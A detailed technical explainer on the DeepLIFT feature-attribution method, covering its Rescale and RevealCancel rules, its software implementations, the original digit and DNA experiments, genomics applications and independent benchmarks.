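The ordinary derivatives count the last term twice, once for each factor, so the total is too large by $\Delta a\, \Delta b$, which is 2 here. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and failed to give meaningful results on recurrent networks with such products. An LSTM multiplies at several gates in every step of the sequence, so these errors can add up.

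The preprint already contained a remedy, which gives half of the shared term to each factor:

$$m_{\Delta a \Delta h} = b^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta b, \qquad m_{\Delta b \Delta h} = a^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a.$$

Each multiplier is the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. In the example the multipliers are 0.5 and 1, so $x_1$ scores $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5 = 1$ and $x_2$ scores 1, and the sum is again 2. For a single product, this split matches the Shapley values and integrated gradients. The counterexample therefore applies to the modified-gradient form, not to every version of DeepLIFT. But the 2017 paper's three rules don't cover products, and the paper leaves recurrent networks as an open question, so Ancona and colleagues had reason to test the method without a product rule.

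With the product rule, the scores again add up to the change in output, but they still depend on how the network groups its factors. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all go from 0 to 1, a network that computes $(ab)c$ gives them scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, while one that computes $a(bc)$ gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each.

Another approach treats a gate as a fixed weight and gives all the credit to the signal it multiplies. kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the documentation for the method's original software, reports that Poerner and colleagues did this in a 2018 comparison on language tasks. In that comparison, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation were the most consistent methods. The approach loses information when the gate changes. If a signal stays at 4 while its gate closes from 1 to 0, the output falls by 4, but every score is zero because the signal hasn't changed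 and the gate can't receive credit. The preprint's rule gives the gate −4.

### Which output to explain

A classifier usually ends in a sigmoid or softmax, and the user has to choose between explaining the probability and explaining the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit. In the preprint's example the output is $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ with a reference of zeros, so the reference output is 0.5:

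| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Scores for the output | Scores for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0 | 100, 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 100, 100 |

The output can't rise by more than 0.5, so a second strong input halves the first one's score even though the first input's effect on the logit is the same. In the 2017 version, $x_1$ goes from 50 to 100 when the second input appears, so its score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while its contribution to the logit doubles. (The paper describes the output in the second case as "still very close to 0". It must be close to 1, because the logit is 200.)

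The problem mainly affects comparisons between different inputs. For a single input, the Rescale rule multiplies every score by the same positive factor at the sigmoid, so the ranking of the features doesn't change. RevealCancel can change the ranking, because it scales the positive and negative contributions separately.

The lower scores are valid for questions about the probability. Either input alone would have produced the same probability, and 0.25 each is also the Shapley division. Logits have a disadvantage too, since beyond a logit of about 10 even large contributions barely change the predicted probability. Logit scores suit questions about how much evidence the network found, which is what most users want to compare across images or DNA sequences.

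A softmax raises a further issue, because a logit can rise without its class becoming more probable. If an input adds 3 to every logit, the probabilities stay the same, but the input scores 3 for every class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the input's mean score over all $n$ classes:

$$C'_i = C_i - \frac{C_1 + \dots + C_n}{n}.$$

Here $C_i$ is the input's score for the logit of class $i$. After the correction, scores of 3, 3 and 3 for three classes become 0, 0 and 0, and scores of 5, 4 and 0 become 2, 1 and −3. The differences between classes stay the same. Summed over all inputs, the corrected scores for a class should equal the change in its logit minus the average change over all logits, so a check of the total has to use that value.

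Calculating the formula directly takes one backward pass per class, but the preprint has a shortcut that needs only one pass in total. For each neuron feeding the softmax layer, it subtracts the average of the neuron's weights to all classes from each of those weights. This doesn't change the probabilities, and an ordinary backward pass then gives the corrected scores.

The correction compares a class with the average of all classes, but a class's probability depends mostly on the other classes with the highest logits. Suppose the logits are 4, 4 and −10, so the first two classes each have a probability of about one half. An input that contributes 1, 1 and −2 to these logits has almost no effect on the first two probabilities. Its corrected score for the first class is still 1, because its mean score across the classes is zero and the correction subtracts nothing. Subtracting one class's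 scores from another's is a better way to explain why the network gave one a higher probability than the other.

### The software packages

Every implementation has to find each unit's activation on both the reference and the actual input, and then change the backward pass. The packages do this in different ways, which determines the rules and networks they support.

| | deeplift | Captum | innsight |
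|---|---|---|---|
| Works with | Keras | PyTorch | Keras, torch and neuralnet models in R |
| Rules | Rescale, RevealCancel | Rescale | Rescale, RevealCancel |
| How it gets the activations | Rebuilds the network | Runs input and reference as one batch | Rebuilds the network |
| Operations without a rule | Needs another package | Ordinary gradient | Needs another package |

The original package, deeplift, converts a saved Keras model into its own layer objects, which keep separate multipliers for the positive and negative parts. The user supplies the reference along with the input. The setting in the introductory example, which kundajelab calls the genomics default, uses RevealCancel on dense layers (where every neuron is connected to the whole previous layer) and Rescale on convolutions. The evidence for this combination comes from the tests on simulated DNA. Other settings apply one rule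 throughout the network.

The DeepLIFT package covers dense and convolutional layers and a handful of activation functions. Its documentation lists Keras 2.2.4 (2018) and TensorFlow 1.14 (2019) as the tested versions, so it may need an old software environment. For other networks, the documentation recommends Captum, SHAP's DeepSHAP or Ancona and colleagues' DeepExplain, none of which supports RevealCancel. According to the documentation, DeepExplain uses ordinary gradients for products, which is likely to break summation-to-delta, so it recommends DeepSHAP for LSTMs and attention.

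Captum runs the existing model once on a batch that joins the inputs with their references. At each nonlinear layer, it splits the stored values in half to get the two activations for the Rescale ratio. It uses the ordinary gradient instead only when the layer's input differs from its reference by less than $10^{-10}$. In single precision, rounding error alone can exceed this threshold and enter the ratio. The user can raise the threshold.

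Captum has rules for the common activation functions, max-pooling, products, division and matrix multiplication. For any other operation it uses the ordinary gradient, without warning that a rule is missing. This is correct for linear operations such as adding or rearranging values, but not for a cube, which has no rule. As $x$ goes from 1 to 2, $x^3$ rises by 7, but the gradient at 2 gives a score of 12.

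The code has other limits:

- It stops with an error if the model uses the same layer object more than once, for example a single ReLU object shared by several layers. Creating a separate object for each use solves this.
- It can't reach the sigmoid and tanh units inside PyTorch's built-in LSTMs, so the user has to write the LSTM out in separate steps.
- It recognises the doubled batch in products and similar functions by checking that the first dimension is even. If a model puts the sequence positions first, and their number is even, the code splits the positions in half instead of separating the input from the reference.

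The last limit follows from reading the code and needn't affect any particular model.

innsight, the R package by Koenen and Wright, copies the model into a network of its own layers, which makes RevealCancel possible. But it accepts only the layer types on its list, and this list includes no products. RevealCancel also requires the activation function to follow its weighted sum directly. If a normalisation layer comes between them, as in many image networks, innsight uses Rescale for that activation even when the user has chosen RevealCancel.

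The innsight manual page *Deep learning important features (DeepLift)* states that the default treatment of max-pooling can violate summation-to-delta when the maximum is at different positions in the two passes. The package has an option to treat the layer as average pooling in the backward pass. If that means the usual weights of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ each, the earlier window gets scores of 1.5 and −2. These add up to −0.5 instead of −2, so summation-to-delta still fails.

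Koenen and Wright compared the packages on 1,600 small untrained networks with 16 inputs each. For both rules, innsight mostly agreed with Captum and deeplift to within $10^{-6}$. The largest differences, up to $10^{-3}$, came from networks with saturated tanh units. The DeepSHAP scores differed more from those of the SHAP package, mainly because of max-pooling. So the choice of package matters little for ordinary layers, but a study that uses max-pooling should name the package and its version.

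The packages also differ in which output they explain. innsight ignores the last activation function by default, so it explains the logit. The deeplift documentation recommends layer index −2 for networks that end in a sigmoid or softmax, but its sample code sets the index to −1, which selects the probability. Captum explains whatever the model returns, so a user who wants logit scores has to make the model return logits. The network in Captum's example returns class probabilities.

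### Checking the total

Users can test the software by checking summation-to-delta, meaning that the scores of all inputs add up to the output on the actual input minus the output on the reference. The scores and this difference must be computed for the same output, either the logit or the probability. With several references, users subtract the average reference output.

Captum does this calculation and returns the gap for each input if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`. innsight prints the sum of the scores and its target value on its plots. In Koenen and Wright's example, which predicts daily bicycle rentals, the scores for one day sum to −1,416 rentals, exactly the difference between that day's prediction and the average. With deeplift, users can add up the scores themselves, and kundajelab also advises checking that the converted network makes the same predictions as the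 original.

A gap much larger than rounding error usually means that the software used an ordinary gradient for some operation. To find that operation, one can work back from the output and score each hidden layer, since the scores of any complete layer should also add up to the change in the output. The faulty operation is just before the earliest layer whose total is still correct. Testing several inputs helps, because a ReLU network may pass the check for an input close to the reference and fail it for others.

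Contributions can sum to the correct total and still be assigned to the wrong inputs. In the pooling example, the preprint's max rule gives the correct total but attributes a fall in the maximum to an input that rose.

### Transformers

Transformers combine several of these difficulties. An attention layer multiplies queries by keys, applies a softmax to the results and multiplies the values by the resulting weights. Captum's rule for matrix products applies the preprint's product rule to every term, so the attention weights and the values share the credit. Captum breaks the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, and each step has its own rule.

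If the model uses a softmax layer object instead, Captum divides each output's change by the change in its own logit. The other logits then get no credit, although raising any of them would lower the output.

The list of functions with rules doesn't include PyTorch's single-call versions of attention and layer normalisation, a step that rescales each position's values. These get ordinary gradients, so the scores for a standard transformer may not add up to the change in the output. Writing both steps out as separate products, softmaxes and divisions avoids this problem, but the scores then depend on how the programmer wrote them. Checking the total is therefore essential for transformers.

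## The authors' tests on digits and DNA

In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on two tasks. On handwritten digits, they used the scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. On simulated DNA, they checked whether the scores picked out motifs they had inserted. RevealCancel did well on both tasks, but it worked best when applied to every layer for the digits and only to the dense layer for the DNA.

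### Turning an 8 into a 3

The digit classifier had two convolutional layers, a dense layer and a softmax, and it classified 99.2% of the MNIST test images correctly. Its convolutions shrank the image by skipping positions, so it needed no pooling layers, and the test avoided the open question of how to pass credit through a maximum.

Shrikumar and colleagues took an image of one digit, such as an 8, and picked a target digit, such as a 3. For every pixel $i$ they subtracted its score for the target class from its score for the original class:

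$$S_i^{\text{diff}} = S_i^{\text{original}} - S_i^{\text{target}}.$$

They then set the pixels with the largest positive differences to zero, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. It equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax divides both by the same total. For example, logits of 4 and 1 give log-odds of 3.

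They repeated this on about 1,000 test images. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds most, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well with 5 steps as with 10, and no better than gradient × input. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass, distinguished the two classes poorly. The example image is the 8 that gradient × input or integrated gradients pushed furthest towards a 6, so it wasn't chosen to favor DeepLIFT.

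Shrikumar and colleagues don't say why RevealCancel did best, but an example with one hidden unit suggests a possible reason. Suppose a unit that supports class 6 computes $\max(0, a - b)$, and the reference is a blank image. The strokes that a 6 shares with an 8 contribute $a = 3$, and the strokes that only the 8 has contribute $b = 5$. The unit outputs zero for both the 8 and the reference, so Rescale gives all these strokes a score of zero. But erasing the extra strokes would switch the unit on. RevealCancel gives those strokes −1.5 for this unit, which marks them as evidence against a 6 and therefore as pixels to erase.

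### What the erasure test can detect

Integrated gradients and gradient × input tied on MNIST, and Shrikumar and colleagues infer from this that saturation and threshold problems are uncommon there. The inference is sound for saturation, because gradient × input gives the inputs of a saturated unit a score of zero. Their pixels would then stay in the image and the conversion would fail. If saturation had been common, integrated gradients should have done better.

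The test is much less sensitive to thresholds. Just above a threshold, gradient × input gives a score that is too large but has the right sign, so the pixel is still erased unless the excess in one class's score flips the sign of the difference between the two classes' scores. The order of the pixels probably mattered little too, because the limit of 157 pixels can seldom have applied. With a blank reference, only inked pixels can have a non-zero score, and ink covers about a fifth of a typical MNIST image. In most images the test must have depended on which pixels had a positive difference, not on its size.

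The comparison of DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient × input was fair, because all three measure against a blank image and an erased pixel is blank. But it only tested removing ink. An 8 contains most of the strokes of a 3 and a 6, so erasing pixels can make it resemble either. Turning a 3 into an 8 requires adding ink, and the blank reference gives empty pixels a score of zero. A half-erased digit may also look unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the change in log-odds reflects the network's response to broken strokes.

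### Hidden neurons in the same network

A later study of the same classifier does depend on the size of the scores. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, compared DeepLIFT with conductance, the counterpart of integrated gradients for hidden units. They first showed that the conductance of a neuron $y$ has a simple form,

$$\text{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha,$$

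where $F$ is the output and $\alpha$ moves the input along the straight line from the reference. One follows the neuron's activation along the way and adds up each small change in it times the gradient at that point. The original formula summed over every input separately, which made it slow to compute. They call their version Neuron Integrated Gradients.

For the comparison, they took the 10% of neurons in a convolutional layer whose activations differed most from their reference values, reset them to those values and ran the rest of the network. They compared the resulting change in the output (the top class's logit minus the mean logit) with the change predicted from the neurons' scores. Completeness guarantees that the two changes match when every neuron in the layer is reset, but not when only some are. The errors below are the average absolute differences between the two changes, and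 the time is for the whole experiment.

| Method | Error, first convolutional layer | Error, second convolutional layer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient × difference-from-reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale everywhere | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 |
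| DeepLIFT, package default | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 |

The first four rows are nearly identical. This is better evidence than the erasure test provides that saturation and thresholds hardly mattered in this network. The researchers warn that the plain gradient may not do as well elsewhere. They also note that better batching would speed up Neuron Integrated Gradients.

Compared with using Rescale in every layer, the package default (RevealCancel in the dense layer, Rescale in the convolutions) reduced the error by 43% in the second convolutional layer and by 7% in the first. The two settings differ only at the dense layer, so the whole reduction comes from using RevealCancel there.

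Part of that gain may come from how they chose the neurons, as the network for $\min(i_1, i_2)$ shows. At $(3, 1)$, resetting either input to its reference of 0 lowers the output by 1. RevealCancel predicts a drop of 0.5 for each input, while Rescale predicts no change for the first and a drop of 1 for the second. The two rules have the same average error, but a test that picks the neurons furthest from their references would include only the first input, where RevealCancel is more accurate.

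The study did not test the setting that had done best in the erasure test, which uses RevealCancel in every layer. It therefore supports the default's use of RevealCancel in dense layers, but not its switch to Rescale in convolutional layers. The evidence for that switch comes from the DNA test.

### Two motifs in simulated DNA

A gene's activity often depends on which motifs occur together. Shrikumar and colleagues simulated this with random sequences of 200 letters into which they inserted up to three copies each of the motifs of two gene-regulating proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained a network with two convolutional layers, a layer that averages over all positions, and a dense layer. It had three yes-or-no outputs: "both present", "GATA1 present" and "TAL1 present". (The paper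 numbers these tasks 1 to 3 where it defines them and 0 to 2 in its results.)

For the DNA sequences, unlike the digits, we know roughly what the scores should be. A TAL1 motif should score high for "TAL1 present" and "both present" but low for "GATA1 present". For "both present", it should score higher if the sequence also contains GATA1. Its score should also rise with the strength of the match. This strength is the logarithm of how many times more likely the letters are under the motif's letter probabilities than under the background's. Shrikumar and colleagues found the five strongest matches to each motif in every test sequence and added up the scores of the letters in each match. They counted a TAL1 match as missed if its strength was above 7, its sequence contained both motifs and its total score for "both present" was zero or less.

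| Method | Strong TAL1 matches missed for "both present" | Rise of the score with match strength |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation × input | None | Sudden, near 7 |
| Gradient × input | Some | Sudden, near 7 |
| Integrated gradients | Some | Gradual |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale everywhere | Some | Gradual |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in the dense layer | None | Gradual |

Guided backpropagation missed no matches because it scored them too generously. It gave TAL1 matches positive scores for "GATA1 present", and its scores for "both present" were no higher when the other motif was also there. The last column is the clearest evidence in either experiment of the threshold problem DeepLIFT was meant to solve, and the Rescale rule is enough to solve it.

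The missed matches have a different cause. An output that should be high only when two signals are both present behaves much like a minimum. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale give all the credit for a minimum to the smaller input, so a TAL1 motif can get no credit when its signal is the stronger of the two. The dense layer combines signals from distant parts of the sequence, which fits the finding that using RevealCancel there was enough to recover the missed motifs.

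Shrikumar and colleagues also found that using RevealCancel in every layer gave noisier scores than using it in the dense layer with Rescale in the convolutions. They think this happens because the filters act as motif detectors, and when a filter stays off, Rescale blocks the credit that RevealCancel would pass to chance partial matches. Their evidence is scatter plots and an example sequence in which the mixture looks cleaner. They report no measure of the noise.

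On the digits, Rescale in the convolutions made things worse. The results may differ because most positions in a DNA sequence contain only background, whereas a filter that an extra stroke has switched off can be strong evidence of which digit it is. The evidence for the mixture comes from one simulation, so it shouldn't be taken as a general rule about early and late layers.

When a sequence contains several TAL1 motifs, RevealCancel divides the credit for TAL1's presence among them. Three strong copies can therefore each score lower than a single copy in another sequence, so a low score doesn't mean a motif is weak.

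The preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues had an earlier version of this test, in which positive sequences contained both GATA and CAGATG and negative sequences contained only one of them. The network reached an area under the curve of 0.907, which means it ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one about 91% of the time. DeepLIFT, which then had no RevealCancel rule, found both patterns in the one sequence the preprint shows, while gradient × input missed GATA. The 2017 results are less favorable to Rescale, and they cover many sequences.

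Most of the earlier network's mistakes came from patterns that arose by chance in the background. If all four letters are equally likely, GATA appears on average about 0.77 times in a 200-letter sequence ($197/4^4$). The "known" answer is therefore partly wrong in a simulation with such short motifs.

### Which rule geneticists use now

DeepLIFT's genomics default never became standard in the field. Researchers have moved to tools without RevealCancel, mainly DeepSHAP. According to kundajelab, DeepSHAP gives the same scores as the Rescale rule for dense layers, convolutions and single-input nonlinear functions. Studies that use DeepSHAP therefore rely on the Rescale rule, which sometimes missed TAL1 in the simulation, although they usually write only "DeepLIFT" or "DeepSHAP".

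Many recent studies apply DeepLIFT to ChromBPNet, a convolutional network developed in Kundaje's group (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025). It takes 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts how accessible the middle 1,000 are in a given cell type. Regulatory proteins can bind to accessible DNA, which laboratories map with enzymes that cut exposed DNA or insert into it. One of the network's outputs predicts the total signal, and the other predicts its distribution along the sequence.

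DeepLIFT helped Pampari and colleagues find a fault in an early version of the network. The scores for the second output highlighted letters that matched no known protein's motif. The team clustered the high-scoring stretches and found that they resembled the sequence preference of Tn5, the enzyme used in one of the two common experiments. The network had learned this preference along with the biology. After the team added a separate component to account for it, the Tn5 patterns disappeared from the scores. Scores from networks trained on the two kinds of experiment also became more similar, and the distance between them fell from 0.15 to 0.10, where 0 means identical.

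Other groups use the scores to find motifs in accessible DNA. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) computed them for every accessible region in each modelled cell type and averaged them over networks trained on different parts of the data. Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2025) published such scores as an open dataset, *HDMA ChromBPNet contribution scores*. *Distinctive DNA sequence features define epigenetic longevity of inflammatory memory* (2026) looked for the motifs that open up DNA at the peak of inflammation. *Sensitive, direct detection of non-coding off-target base editor unwinding and editing* (2025) applied the method to gene-editing safety. Of 20 unintended sites that an editor reached, 17 lay outside protein-coding sequence. Five of those 17 were in accessible DNA, and one of the five also carried the marks of an active enhancer (a stretch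 of DNA that boosts a gene). The researchers used ChromBPNet and DeepLIFT to judge what an edit there would do.

Studies use different references. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* (2025) and *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) each used 20 shuffled copies that preserve the letter pairs. *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* (2025) used 100. *Base-pair resolution conservation data improves cell type specific sequence-to-expression prediction* (2026) used 32 real sequences in which no gene starts, so its scores explain a gene's activity relative to DNA with little activity.

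### Checks against laboratory data

Pampari and colleagues compared their scores with data on where proteins bind. For the protein CTCF, their motif scores correlated at more than 0.89 with reference scores from a second network, trained on measured CTCF binding. The correlation was −0.1 for the region's accessibility alone and 0.2 for an established method that looks for the "footprint" of a bound protein. But the reference scores were also contribution scores, from a closely related network, so an error that the attribution method makes in both networks would raise the correlation.

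Much of the other evidence for ChromBPNet tests the network rather than DeepLIFT. The network's predicted changes in accessibility correlated at up to 0.76 with the measured effects of genetic variants, but each prediction needs only two forward passes, one for each version of the sequence. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (2026) measures variant effects in neurons in the same way. DeepLIFT is used to explain the predicted change. In one patient with a severe developmental disorder, ChromBPNet predicted that a new mutation would reduce accessibility by 40%, and the DeepLIFT scores attributed this to a new binding site for the repressor NR2F1. In mouse embryos, the mutation abolished the enhancer's activity in the forebrain, hindbrain and eyes, while a nearby mutation predicted to be harmless had no effect. The experiment confirmed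 the predicted loss but didn't test whether NR2F1 was responsible.

Magnitov, van der Weide and colleagues (2026) tested the scores more directly in *Mapping functional non-coding variation in individual human genomes*. People inherit two copies of each chromosome, and a variant on one copy can make a region more accessible there than on the other. Both copies are in the same cells, so each serves as a control for the other. The researchers trained ChromBPNet on cells from five people, after removing all regions that differed between the copies. They then computed the scores for both versions of each region and took the difference within a 50-letter window around the variant.

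This score difference correlated with the measured difference at 0.3 where accessibility differed between the copies and at 0.1 where it didn't. The scores could reliably explain about 35% of the differing regions. For many variants the score difference was close to zero, so the scores indicated the direction of an effect better than its size. DeepLIFT is not the only cause of the low correlation. The network's errors contribute to it, and so does the narrow window, which leaves out any change in credit further away.

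The scores also produced false positives. In regions equally accessible on both copies, they often indicated that a variant had destroyed a motif, but in most of these cases the protein bound both copies equally well. One such variant was in a CTCF motif at the start of the gene *PPIF*, whose expression did not change measurably.

At other sites the laboratory data agreed with the scores. Where the two copies differed and the scores indicated a broken motif on one of them, proteins from five families bound more to the intact copy. Regions with intact motifs on both copies showed no strong imbalance in binding.

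*Modelling transcription with explainable AI uncovers context-specific epigenetic gene regulation* (2025) tested DeepSHAP and two other SHAP algorithms on a model that predicts gene activity from measured protein binding, so the scores apply to proteins rather than letters of DNA. The researchers removed three of the proteins from cells, one at a time, and found that the scores correlated with how much each gene's activity changed.

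Magnitov and colleagues also edited the DNA at one site. Judging by the scores, a rare variant in one person's cells, a G in place of a T, had broken a binding site for the protein OCT2 in an enhancer 64,700 letters from the start of the gene *PIK3R5*. Experiments confirmed that OCT2 binds preferentially to the version with the T. When the researchers changed the G back to a T, the gene's expression rose 1.83-fold, and the increase came from the edited copy. These results confirm the effects that the scores had suggested, on OCT2 binding and on the gene's expression, but only for one variant, which the researchers had picked because it stood out.

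## Independent tests

Shrikumar and colleagues designed the digit and DNA experiments themselves. Other researchers have since run their own tests of DeepLIFT, mostly on image classifiers. Nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network, so these tests measure other properties, such as how well the scores predict the effect of removing inputs, or whether the scores change when the network's weights do.

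### Removing random groups of inputs

Ancona and colleagues distrust judging heatmaps by eye, because people prefer explanations that match their own expectations, even if the network works differently. In their example, a network with sigmoid units classifies a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, which a person might find convincing because the hole is what makes the digit a zero. Occlusion, which removes one pixel at a time, did not give that space high scores. When the researchers removed pixels in order of their scores, the output changed faster with occlusion's ranking at first, and faster with integrated gradients' ranking only after about 20 pixels. They concluded that occlusion better describes each pixel's effect alone, while integrated gradients better captures the effect of many pixels together.

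(The empty pixels could get credit here because the images were scaled from −1 for the background to 1 for ink. The reference of zeros was therefore a uniform grey image, not a blank page.)

To test this systematically, they defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ inputs, the scores of those inputs add up to the change in the output $F$ when they are all set to zero:

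$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = F(x) - F(x_{[S=0]}).$$

If $n$ is the total number of inputs, this property is summation-to-delta with a reference of zeros. If $n$ is 1, occlusion satisfies it by definition. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study satisfies it for every $n$ unless the network behaves linearly. For example, suppose a network outputs the minimum of its two inputs, which are 3 and 1. Removing either input lowers the output by 1, so each score would have to be 1. Removing both also lowers it by 1, so the scores would have to add up to 1, not 2.

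They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each input and each $n$, from 1 to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and calculated the correlation between the sum of the scores and the change in the output. They averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs from each dataset.

A correlation ignores the size of the errors, which matters when interpreting the results. Take $\max(0,\ i_1 + i_2 - i_3)$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, for which Rescale gives scores of 1, 1 and −1 and RevealCancel gives 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5:

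| Inputs removed | Fall in the output | Sum of Rescale scores | Sum of RevealCancel scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| $i_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| $i_3$ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| $i_1, i_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $i_1, i_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $i_2, i_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both rules have a correlation of 1 for single inputs and for pairs, although Rescale predicts a fall of 2 for the first pair and the output falls by only 1. The correlation shows whether a method gives higher scores to groups of inputs that matter more, but not whether the scores are the right size.

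Ancona and colleagues tested small networks on MNIST with four different activation functions, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the larger Inception V3 on 1,000 photographs, and two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their version of DeepLIFT used the Rescale rule, with ordinary gradients at pooling layers.

Rescale and integrated gradients behaved almost identically in every test except the one with an LSTM that classified film reviews, where Rescale failed. The LSTM classified 87.3% of the reviews correctly, the same as the simpler network on which DeepLIFT worked, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the result. The researchers attribute the failure to the products in the LSTM's gates, for which their version of DeepLIFT had no rule.

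Agreement between the methods is more informative on some networks than on others. On the simpler film-review network, every method gave the same results because the network was so shallow that each word contributed almost independently of the others. On Inception V3, the most realistic network, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output, so a close match with integrated gradients is weak evidence that DeepLIFT's scores are good.

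The 2018 language comparison by Poerner, Roth and Schütze, which favoured DeepLIFT, tested six families of explanation methods on five network architectures and three collections of text. Some tasks depended on a short stretch of text and others on a long one. The two studies are compatible because treating gates as fixed weights avoids the products that broke the other version. The LSTM result therefore does not show that DeepLIFT fails on recurrent networks in general.

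### Whether the last layers matter

The last layers of an image classifier determine whether it outputs "dog" or "cat", so an explanation of that output should change if those layers change. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) checked this for eight methods that modify the backward pass, including DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation and LRP, using 200 images and two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one test they replaced the networks' weights with random numbers, and in another they randomised the signal that starts the backward pass at the output. Of the eight methods, only DeepLIFT produced heatmaps that depended on the later layers.

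The other methods fail because of how they treat signs. Several of them pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a table of numbers that are all zero or positive. Repeated multiplication of this kind makes different signals more and more alike. Suppose that the signal for "dog" starts as $(1, 0)$ and the signal for "cat" as $(0, 1)$, and that each layer multiplies them by one of these matrices:

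$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine similarity of two signals is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

| Layers passed | Signals with $A$ | Similarity | Signals with $B$ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 0 | $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 0 |
| 1 | $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ | 0.8 | $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$ | 0 |
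| 2 | $(5, 4)$ and $(4, 5)$ | 0.976 | $(3, 4)$ and $(-4, 3)$ | 0 |
| 3 | $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$ | 0.997 | $(2, 11)$ and $(-11, 2)$ | 0 |

After three layers of $A$, the explanations for "dog" and "cat" are nearly the same, apart from their overall size. The later layers' effect on the signal has been lost, and only the earlier layers still shape the heatmap. Sixt and colleagues measure this with cosine similarity convergence, which tracks how quickly the similarity approaches 1 as the signals move back through the network. With negative numbers, convergence can still happen but is no longer guaranteed.

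DeepLIFT keeps negative numbers because its Linear rule lets positive and negative signals mix. The rule multiplies each signal by its signed weight, so it subtracts what arrives through negative weights from what arrives through positive ones. This subtraction allows two signals to stay different. When Sixt and colleagues stopped the positive and negative signals in DeepLIFT from mixing, it failed like the other methods, which is good evidence that the mixing had prevented the failure.

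The subtraction occurs with either rule for nonlinear units, so the result isn't a reason to prefer Rescale or RevealCancel.

Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because a method that doesn't depend on the last layers can't explain a choice between classes. A method can pass and still divide the credit badly. The plain gradient, for example, depends on every layer but gives a saturated unit's inputs a score of zero.

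### A benchmark on photographs

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes new attribution methods and compares them with many older ones, including DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. The comparison used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 565 ImageNet photographs for which the exact outline of the object is known. These are four of its measures:

- **Score inside the object:** the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that falls within the object's outline.
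- **Pointing game:** the share of photographs in which the highest-scoring pixel is inside the object.
- **Logit after removal:** roughly the average logit of the correct class while the top-scoring fifth of the pixels is replaced, step by step, with the image's average value. Lower is better, because removing important pixels should reduce the logit.
- **Change under noise:** the largest change in the heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph, divided by the size of the original heatmap. Lower is better. The researchers measured this on 200 of the photographs.

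| Network | Method | Score inside the object | Pointing game | Logit after removal | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Gradient | 0.522 | 0.738 | 10.96 | 1.212 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 0.770 | 11.89 | 1.132 |
| VGG-16 | DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.542 | 0.701 | 9.32 | 1.193 |
| VGG-16 | LRP, ε-rule | 0.613 | 0.832 | 8.61 | 1.173 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 0.481 | 0.556 | 5.91 | 1.448 |
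| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 0.635 | 5.83 | 1.203 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.543 | 0.727 | 5.29 | 1.273 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP, ε-rule | 0.603 | 0.775 | 5.14 | 1.246 |

DeepLIFT beat both the gradient and integrated gradients in the removal test on both networks. On ResNet-50, the 95% confidence interval was 5.15 to 5.43 for DeepLIFT, below the 5.69 to 5.96 for integrated gradients. On VGG-16, integrated gradients did worse than the plain gradient, possibly because integrated gradients used a black reference while the test replaced removed pixels with the image's average value.

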